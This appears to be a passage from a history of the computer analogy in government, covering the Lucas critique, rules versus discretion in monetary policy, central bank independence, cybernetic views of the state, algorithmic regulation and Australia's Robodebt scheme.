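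One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new machinery. Firms have no reason to hurry if they think the credit is permanent, but if they expect it to disappear next year, they will buy now. An earlier estimate of the credit's impact had effectively treated it as permanent. Lucas roughly calculated that a credit typically available for one year after five years without it would have about 4.5 times that impact.

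His main target was the Phillips curve. In 1958 Phillips had found that, over almost a century, British wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Humphrey (1986) describes how the relationship began to break down once policymakers tried to use it.

Lucas explained why this might happen. A producer who sees the price of his goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are going up. If he mistakes inflation for demand, he produces more. If people expect 2 percent inflation and it is 4 percent in some years, output will be higher in those years, and an economist will find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

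Lucas praised the models for forecasting well a few months ahead. Forecasters constantly adjusted their equations to recent errors, which works while policy stays much the same. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare policies nobody has tried.

### A promise worth breaking

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the aims of policy and that the government knows the effects of its actions, which removes the objections that Lindblom and others had made to systems analysis. They showed that even then, a government that always does what is best in the current situation can end up with a worse result than one that cannot depart from its original plan.

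In one of their cases, a government does not want houses on a flood plain and says it will build no dams there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Stokey (2003) emphasises in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this kind of problem can arise even if all households are identical, so it does not require greed or conflict.

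Inflation works the same way in a small example. Let p be inflation, e the inflation people expect, and y output, measured from its sustainable level. Output rises only when inflation is a surprise, so y = p − e. The government would like output to be 2 and inflation to be zero, and it tries to minimise

cost = p² + (y − 2)²

If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it and it keeps its word, output is 0 and the cost is 4. But once people have set wages and prices on that basis, the government can do better by choosing p = 1, which raises output to 1 and reduces the cost to 2. People who understand this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect inflation of e, the government's best choice is p = 1 + e/2.

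| Expected inflation | Government's best choice | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

People get the inflation they expect only at 2. Output is then no higher than if the government had kept its promise, but the cost has doubled from 4 to 8. The government cannot easily undo this, because cutting inflation to zero while people still expect 2 lowers output to −2 and raises the cost to 16.

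Kydland and Prescott also simulated economists who repeatedly revise their policy. In each round, the economists estimate how firms invest, calculate the best tax credit, watch firms change their behaviour, and estimate again. In one run, performance improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, until the economy was doing clearly worse than if the credit had never varied. In another, the swings grew with every round. Each policy was correct for the behaviour the economists had just observed, but adopting it changed that behaviour. Usually, the process settled on a policy that a simple feedback rule could beat.

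### Rules and independent central banks

Milton Friedman had long wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate because he thought officials knew too little to do better. Stanley Fischer (1988) describes the obvious reply that officials with discretion can always follow a rule that gives good results. The example above shows the flaw in this reply, since officials with discretion would choose zero inflation only if they could not gain by abandoning it later. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress should pass simple rules for money and taxes that took effect after two years, so that nobody could use them for a surprise.

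Most countries delegated the decision instead. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example gives inflation four times the weight the public does, inflation settles at 0.5 instead of 2, and the public's loss, measured with its own weights, is 4.25. This is close to the 4 achieved by a kept promise, without requiring a promise. But the banker must be safe from dismissal, or the government will replace him when it wants surprise inflation. Rogoff also saw that such a banker will do too little to stabilize output after a shock such as a rise in oil prices.

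New Zealand gave its central bank operational independence and an inflation target under a 1989 law, Britain let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997, and the European Central Bank began with strong legal protection for its independence. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth. This fits the theory, but independence may not be the cause, because a public that hates inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent bank.

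The example depends heavily on the government wanting output of 2. If it aimed for the sustainable level, zero, it would have no reason to break its promise. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that he and his colleagues had not tried to push output beyond that level. Reputation can also restrain a government. Breaking the promise gains the government 2 once, but if people then expect inflation of 2, the government loses an extra 4 in each later period. A government that expects to stay in office may keep its promise without a law requiring it, while one that faces an election next month has less reason to.

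### Putting expectations into the model

Lucas's argument also suggested a repair, which was to simulate policies on the assumption that people forecast rationally. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with existing models, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Modellers commonly run such simulations by guessing what people expect, running the model, replacing the guess with the result, and repeating until the two agree. In the table above, this procedure leads from a guess of 0 towards 2.

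Kydland and Prescott denied that this rescued optimal control. A controller that knows how people form expectations still has a reason to break its promise once they have acted on it. But the modeller can compare rules that a government commits itself to in advance, and this is what central banks came to do. The best-known rule, which John Taylor published in 1993, is

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

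At 2 percent inflation and a zero gap, the interest rate is 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent, the rate goes to 7. This is a proportional feedback rule of the kind that Phillips had studied in 1954. The argument against discretion did not end control engineering in economic policy, because a binding rule can still require officials to respond to new figures. However, Hall and colleagues saw no strong theoretical reason to expect simple rules to perform better than the full optimal rule when the model is wrong.

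### How much do people react?

The critique is logically sound, but its practical importance depends on how much behaviour changes. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the published tests in 1995 and found almost no evidence that it mattered in the data. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking people were less stable across changes in American monetary policy than older models without them. But when Jesper Lindé ran the usual test on artificial data from an economy built so that the critique held, the test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that the effect is always large, but not to assume that it is absent.

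The American disinflation of the early 1980s is just as hard to interpret. The Federal Reserve announced that it would bring inflation down and did so, but unemployment reached almost 11 percent. If people had believed the announcement and adjusted their wages at once, unemployment should have risen only slightly. Either they formed expectations slowly from past inflation, as the older models assumed, or they did not believe the Federal Reserve. An economist can offer the second explanation after any disinflation that raises unemployment sharply, which makes the theory difficult to refute without a separate measure of belief.

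Katherine Moos considers another reason for the critique's success in a paper abstracted in URPE's *New Working Paper by Katherine Moos* (2016). She asks whether Lucas improved the theory of policy or changed what economists thought policy was worth, though he could have done both. Economists needed no statistical test to accept that people respond to a tax credit they expect to lose, but distrusting active government in general on that basis requires evidence of how large such responses are.

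### Who chooses the weights?

Critics of independent central banks object that unelected officials should not decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. Bray's welfare functions illustrate the objection, since he sketched different weights for Labour and Conservative governments. Rogoff's banker is useful because his weights differ from the public's.

Defenders reply that voters lose nothing, because inflation cannot raise output permanently. This holds in the example, where output always returns to zero, but not when an oil shock raises prices and lowers output together. The bank must then decide how quickly to bring inflation down. Lowering it faster puts more people out of work, and those people are rarely the ones who gain most from stable prices.

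Lucas did not claim that experts should rule. He could find no theoretical argument that delegating decisions to a person or group would do worse than following a rule, but he thought nobody could show scientifically that it would do better. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", and noted that this suited a preference for democracy. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that the public would notice if policymakers broke them.

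Since 1997, Britain has divided the choice between the government and the Bank of England. The Chancellor sets a numerical inflation target, which is part of the criterion that Higgins asked for in 1978. The government also gives the Bank a general instruction to support growth and employment, without a weight for either. After a shock, the nine appointed members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee settle the balance between inflation and these other aims by voting on the interest rate.

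## Did the analogy change institutions or only the language about them?

The computer analogy clearly changed how scholars and officials talked about government. Its effect on the offices they set up is harder to establish, and its effect on what governments decided is even harder to establish.

### What would count as evidence

A historian can show a change in vocabulary just by finding the words and dating them. Engineers used "input", "output" and "feedback" before Easton did, and by the 1970s these words were in introductory politics textbooks. Business leaders still use cybernetic language. In *Cybernetics and Critique / Kybernetik und Kritik*, Nosthoff looks for the origins of the digital revolution in cybernetics. Elon Musk describes his platform X as a form of "cybernetic superintelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg views companies as "learning organisms", but neither phrase is evidence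 of how X or Meta makes decisions.

To show that the analogy shaped an office or a budget, a historian needs documents in which the founders relied on it, and a reason to think they would otherwise have built something different. Chile's Project Cybersyn meets this standard because Beer took its levels of management from the nervous system. Program budgeting does not, because Hitch and his colleagues compared costs and effects as economists, and they could group government spending by objective without thinking of the government as a computer.

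To judge whether the analogy changed a decision, a historian also has to estimate what would have happened without it. *The rise of data and the death of politics* (Morozov, 2014) opens with Gloria Placente, who drove from Queens towards a Bronx beach on 24 August 1965. As she crossed a bridge, police radioed her number plate to an operator, who checked it on a UNIVAC computer against a list of 110,000 cars. The check showed that she had never answered a summons for driving through a red light, and officers stopped her. Without the computer they would have let her pass. But the police could use a computer without thinking of the police as one, so her case is evidence for the influence of computers, not of the analogy.

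### How historians explain the change

McKelvey argues that computer models became fundamental to political practice and to how people imagine political futures. In his view, people came to find it easier to picture politics working like a computer than working through people, and computed reasoning became the standard for judging other political thought. Policymakers in Washington have tended to dismiss health reforms that the Congressional Budget Office would not credit with savings, which fits this claim. But Congress would have needed an official estimate even if nobody had ever compared government to a computer.

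McKelvey does not want people to stop modelling politics. He admires *Hidden Agenda*, a Cold War computer game in which the player leads a fictional Latin American country. He saw in it a sign that computers could help people imagine different kinds of politics, while others were trying to build ever more realistic simulations.

Rohde calls the attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to predict and manage social change with computers the "cybernetic state". She credits the new tools with helping officials handle data. But she argues that officials and scholars came to equate computation with good policy, and so devalued case studies, ethics, political theory and what citizens knew from experience. New York's fire closures fit her account, since the judge who heard the firefighters' challenge accepted the closures as purely scientific. Most federal agencies fit it less well, because they kept budgeting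 much as before.

Rohde writes that government by computer was "as much fantasy as reality", because competing interests and values kept interfering. But by the early 1980s, research on international relations at the University of Southern California had led to an automated conflict monitoring system in the White House. Its installation shows that the idea could win funding and a place in government. To show that the system affected decisions, a historian would need a case in which the president's staff acted differently because of one of its warnings.

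Seibel describes a change in reasoning. He holds that political cybernetics was the first to treat politics explicitly as a problem of information and communication. In "Fazit", from his later book *Cybernetic Government* (2016), he explains that engineering knowledge could become a political technology because people could always read the central cybernetic models as models of social operations too.

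Hunter Heyck starts from large organisations instead. Bryson's *System and Interdisciplinarity in Historical Perspective* summarises his idea of a "bureaucratic worldview", in which societies, organisms and machines are all complex hierarchies that adapt in pursuit of a purpose. The social scientists who shared it included Easton and Simon, but also the economist Paul Samuelson, who took much of his mathematics from physics rather than from Wiener. If Heyck is right, the computer analogy was one expression of a wider outlook. Heyck's *Age of System* suggests that this outlook could have reached government through schools of business and public administration, where these scholars trained decision-makers. That is plausible, but this influence would have been slow and left few traces in any particular decision.

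The outlook also spread among people with no interest in computers. Vincent August's *Technologisches Regieren* argues that intellectuals such as Michel Foucault and Niklas Luhmann drew on cybernetics to replace the idea of a sovereign authority that stands above society and commands it.

### Did the computer copy the clerk?

In *The Government Machine*, Agar argues that influence ran from government to the computer. He traces the mechanisation of British government work from the nineteenth century and calls the general-purpose computer the apotheosis of the civil servant. Weller's (2005) review of the book describes how the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854 divided office work into "intellectual" and "mechanical" labour. The reformers wanted a service that would work the same way whichever party was in power, and hoped people would trust it more. So officials were already trying to make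 government follow rules mechanically when engineers began to design machines that could do so.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation is good evidence for Agar's argument. Turing worked out what a general-purpose machine could do by analysing a person who calculates on paper, following fixed rules and looking at a few symbols at a time. But such a person could work in an observatory or an insurance company as easily as in Whitehall. When von Neumann described the stored-program design in 1945, he compared its parts with nerve cells. Louis Couffignal did model his machine on an office of human calculators, but it had no stored program.

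Agar is more convincing about the demand for computers. According to Simply Charly's *Turing and the Universal Machine*, he asks what sort of society would need a general-purpose machine and looks for the answer in the large organisations that grew up with the Industrial Revolution. Times Higher Education's *A Big Brother's dream machine* (2004) stresses that he does not claim that calculating machines pushed British government in a particular direction. Offices became more machine-like while inventors developed machines to serve them. On this account, a government office resembles a computer partly because the two developed together, so the likeness tells us less about politics than Deutsch hoped.

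### Money, war and older reforms

A historian can tell much of this story without mentioning the analogy. Horvath (2018), in *Ideals of Order*, traces rational administration in the United States to municipal reformers and the new social science professions after 1870. Reformers first called for honest officials, then for efficient ones, and eventually for a comparison of alternatives and trade-offs. By the middle of the twentieth century, this way of working was established in federal offices.

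The Technocracy movement of the 1930s wanted engineers to run society, years before anyone had an electronic computer. Mueller reports in *Control* that it had hundreds of thousands of members in the United States and Canada, and that its followers grew excited about cybernetics in the 1950s. Cybernetics gave them a new way to describe their existing belief that engineers should rule.

Military funding is the other main rival explanation. Mueller cites Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002), which argues that RAND and the Office of Naval Research helped turn economics into a science of information processing because the military had supply chains and nuclear strategy to manage. Civilian contracts were attractive too. California's legislative analyst, A. Alan Post, praised Hoos for exposing one of America's most "fashionable and profitable intellectual games".

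Historians disagree about whether funding affected what researchers found. In *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, Schrader describes some who see little connection and argue that the Pentagon wanted neutral research more than any particular result. He replies that they should ask why the ideal of the neutral observer became so popular just when social scientists came to depend on the state. Following the sociologist George Steinmetz, he adds that the postwar economy, with its mass-produced goods and wages tied to productivity, made people's behaviour look regular enough for general laws about it to seem believable.

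American funding cannot explain why Soviet economists described their economy as a set of control loops, or why a Marxist president in Chile invited Beer. But the Soviet case is also evidence against the idea that the analogy changed institutions, because the ministries kept guarding their data even after the ruling party put cybernetics in its program. The analogy seems to have affected institutions mainly where someone with money and authority already wanted what its advocates recommended, as Flores did in Chile.

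In redistricting, the law changed before computers were brought in. In 1964 the Supreme Court required states to give their legislative districts nearly equal populations. The case came from Alabama, where the largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest. Steingart argues in *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s* that the principle of "one person, one vote" made it possible to use computers for the task. A program can equalise populations much more easily than it can judge whether a mining town and a farming valley belong together. Here judges had made a number the main test of fairness, whereas Rohde blames faith in computation for pushing aside knowledge that does not fit a model.

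### Parliaments, elections, conflict and legitimacy

The analogy may have changed what people thought political institutions were for. A legislature can look like a bottleneck to someone who sees government as an information processor, because bills wait for committees while conditions change. The political scientist Martin Landau used the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion in a 1969 article on redundancy. Engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them, and Landau saw federalism, judicial review and a second legislative chamber as duplication of this kind.

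Suppose that 80 of 100 bills are good and 20 are harmful, and that each chamber passes 90 percent of the good bills and half of the harmful ones. One chamber alone would pass 72 good bills and 10 harmful ones. Adding a second chamber that judges independently would reduce this to about 65 good bills and 5 harmful ones. Whether the second chamber is worth the delay depends on how much damage harmful laws do. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which bills are harmful, but legislators spend much of their time disagreeing about this.

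For Chile, Beer proposed a project called Cyberfolk, which would have put a dial in every home so that people could show how happy they were with a policy or a televised speech. Mueller asks how turning the dial would lead to a law, and whether the result would bind the government. An election does bind the government, because the losers have to leave office, even though it can carry far less information than a single opinion poll. By Shannon's measure, a contest between two equally likely winners carries one bit. Mueller's objection is a good one against the dial but not against cybernetics, in which a reading counts as feedback only if it changes something.

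Engineers try to remove noise, which is anything that interferes with a message. Morozov accuses Silicon Valley of treating political disagreement the same way, as an unfortunate leftover that more data will clear up. He calls the result "politics without politics", because many conflicts come from opposed interests or beliefs. If two districts each want a waste incinerator built in the other, accurate emissions figures will not change either district's mind.

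Deutsch's work offers the best defence of the analogy, because his account of why closed governments fail gives rulers a reason to tolerate critics. Seibel notes that Deutsch and Wiener both warned repeatedly against technocratic thinking, and that Deutsch placed his theory in a tradition that hoped for a world without coercion. Deutsch expected a free flow of information to reduce the need for anyone to rule by command. Seibel finds this paradoxical, because the hierarchy disappears only inside a system of total control.

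Deutsch's argument for protecting critics also has a more practical weakness. It rests on their usefulness to the government, so it gives the government more reason to listen to them than to let them hold power. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. A government can therefore learn a great deal from its critics without letting them replace it.

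The language of inputs and outputs also entered debates about why people should accept a government's authority. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Scholars often apply these terms to the European Union, whose defenders have pointed to its results when critics called it undemocratic. But Easton's model does not reduce legitimacy to performance, because diffuse support survives bad results. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, found that they judged the police and courts more by whether the procedure seemed fair than by whether the result went their way.

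The Victorian reformers wanted government to be a machine that applies the same rule to everyone, as a program does, which fits the idea that authority depends on fair procedure. More recent admirers of feedback have usually had in mind something closer to a thermostat. People judge a thermostat by whether the room is warm, not by how it works, so this version of the analogy fits the idea that authority depends on results.

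### Regulation as a search engine

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, proposed in his 2013 essay *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* that governments learn from companies such as Google, which keeps testing its search results and changes its algorithms when the results are poor. He set four conditions:

1. Regulators have a deep understanding of the outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are achieving it.
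3. Algorithms adjust the rules as new data arrive.
4. Someone periodically checks whether the algorithms themselves are working.

Under O'Reilly's proposal, laws would set goals, rights and limits, while agencies would update the detailed regulations as programmers update code. A central bank with an inflation target comes close to this, but few other public bodies have such a clear target. In February 2014 McCormick asked O'Reilly on Twitter whether "wicked problems" fail to meet his first condition, because people with conflicting values do not share a desired outcome.

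In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, Morozov calls the proposal "a far cry from Beer's socialist utopia" but finds in both the same principle of collecting as much data as possible and analysing them in real time. To illustrate the proposal's reasoning, he asks why a city should ban taxi drivers from dropping sandwich wrappers on the back seat if passengers can punish them with a one-star rating. Ratings may work for wrappers, which passengers can see, but they work badly for insurance or for the hours a driver has gone without sleep.

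Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) takes up O'Reilly's example of enforcing speed limits automatically. All software has bugs, which raises the question of how a driver could appeal against a program she has no right to inspect. O'Reilly's fourth condition, a periodic check, partly answers this, but it finds only errors common enough to show up in the statistics. A person with an unusual case needs someone who will look at it now and can overrule the program.

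### Decisions without an author

The economist Dan Davies used Beer's ideas to explain such failures in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He describes "accountability sinks", in which a rule or a computer determines the outcome, frontline staff cannot change it, and complaints never reach anyone who can. Airline gate staff, for example, can apologise for a cancelled flight but cannot rebook the passenger. Davies sees this as a broken feedback loop, and one repair he suggests is a channel that carries urgent complaints past the normal levels of management.

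Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe case. From 2015 the government compared people's welfare claims with their annual tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe the benefits back. Anyone who received a debt letter had to disprove the debt. In 2019 the government conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful, and it later agreed to refund or cancel about 470,000 of them.

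Unlike most of the projects in this history, Robodebt clearly changed decisions about individuals, and on a large scale. But ministers adopted it to save money by using fewer staff and collecting more repayments, and they did not need a theory of government as a computer to find that attractive. Davies's use of the analogy is more helpful for explaining why the scheme lasted so long, even though many people told officials that their debts were wrong and the government kept sending letters.

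*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, reverses the analogy by comparing computers to institutions. It argues that language models are more like markets and bureaucracies than minds because they, too, turn more information than anyone could handle into summaries people can use. A price summarises supply and demand, and an official category such as "unemployed" summarises millions of different lives, losing most of the detail. The comparison draws attention to who gains from a summary and who can correct it. It fits less well when a model carries out a long task by itself than when it condenses documents, because prices and categories do not take actions.

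Mueller rejects comparisons of society to a machine or an animal, because society's parts are people who have their own aims and can disagree about who should be in control. He accepts that a firm or an agency is somewhat more like a machine, because it is supposed to have a definite objective. He writes that most attempts to apply cybernetics to a whole society have been "practical failures if not outright threats to human freedom".

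His distinction explains why Glushkov's institute could automate a television factory but could not reorganise the Soviet economy. The distinction is less clear for public agencies, because a fire department choosing between equal service and the lowest average delay faces the same kind of disagreement as the city around it. Mueller also describes Cybersyn as an attempt to run Chile's economy from a central hub. That description overlooks the rule that gave factories the first warning and time to respond.

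He still sees a place for feedback in politics. He thinks a true cybernetics of society is still missing and that digital technology has made it essential. He reads Wiener as believing that when people are controlled, their feedback should also control the controllers. An election meets that requirement, as does an appeal tribunal that can cancel a debt, but a satisfaction survey does not.
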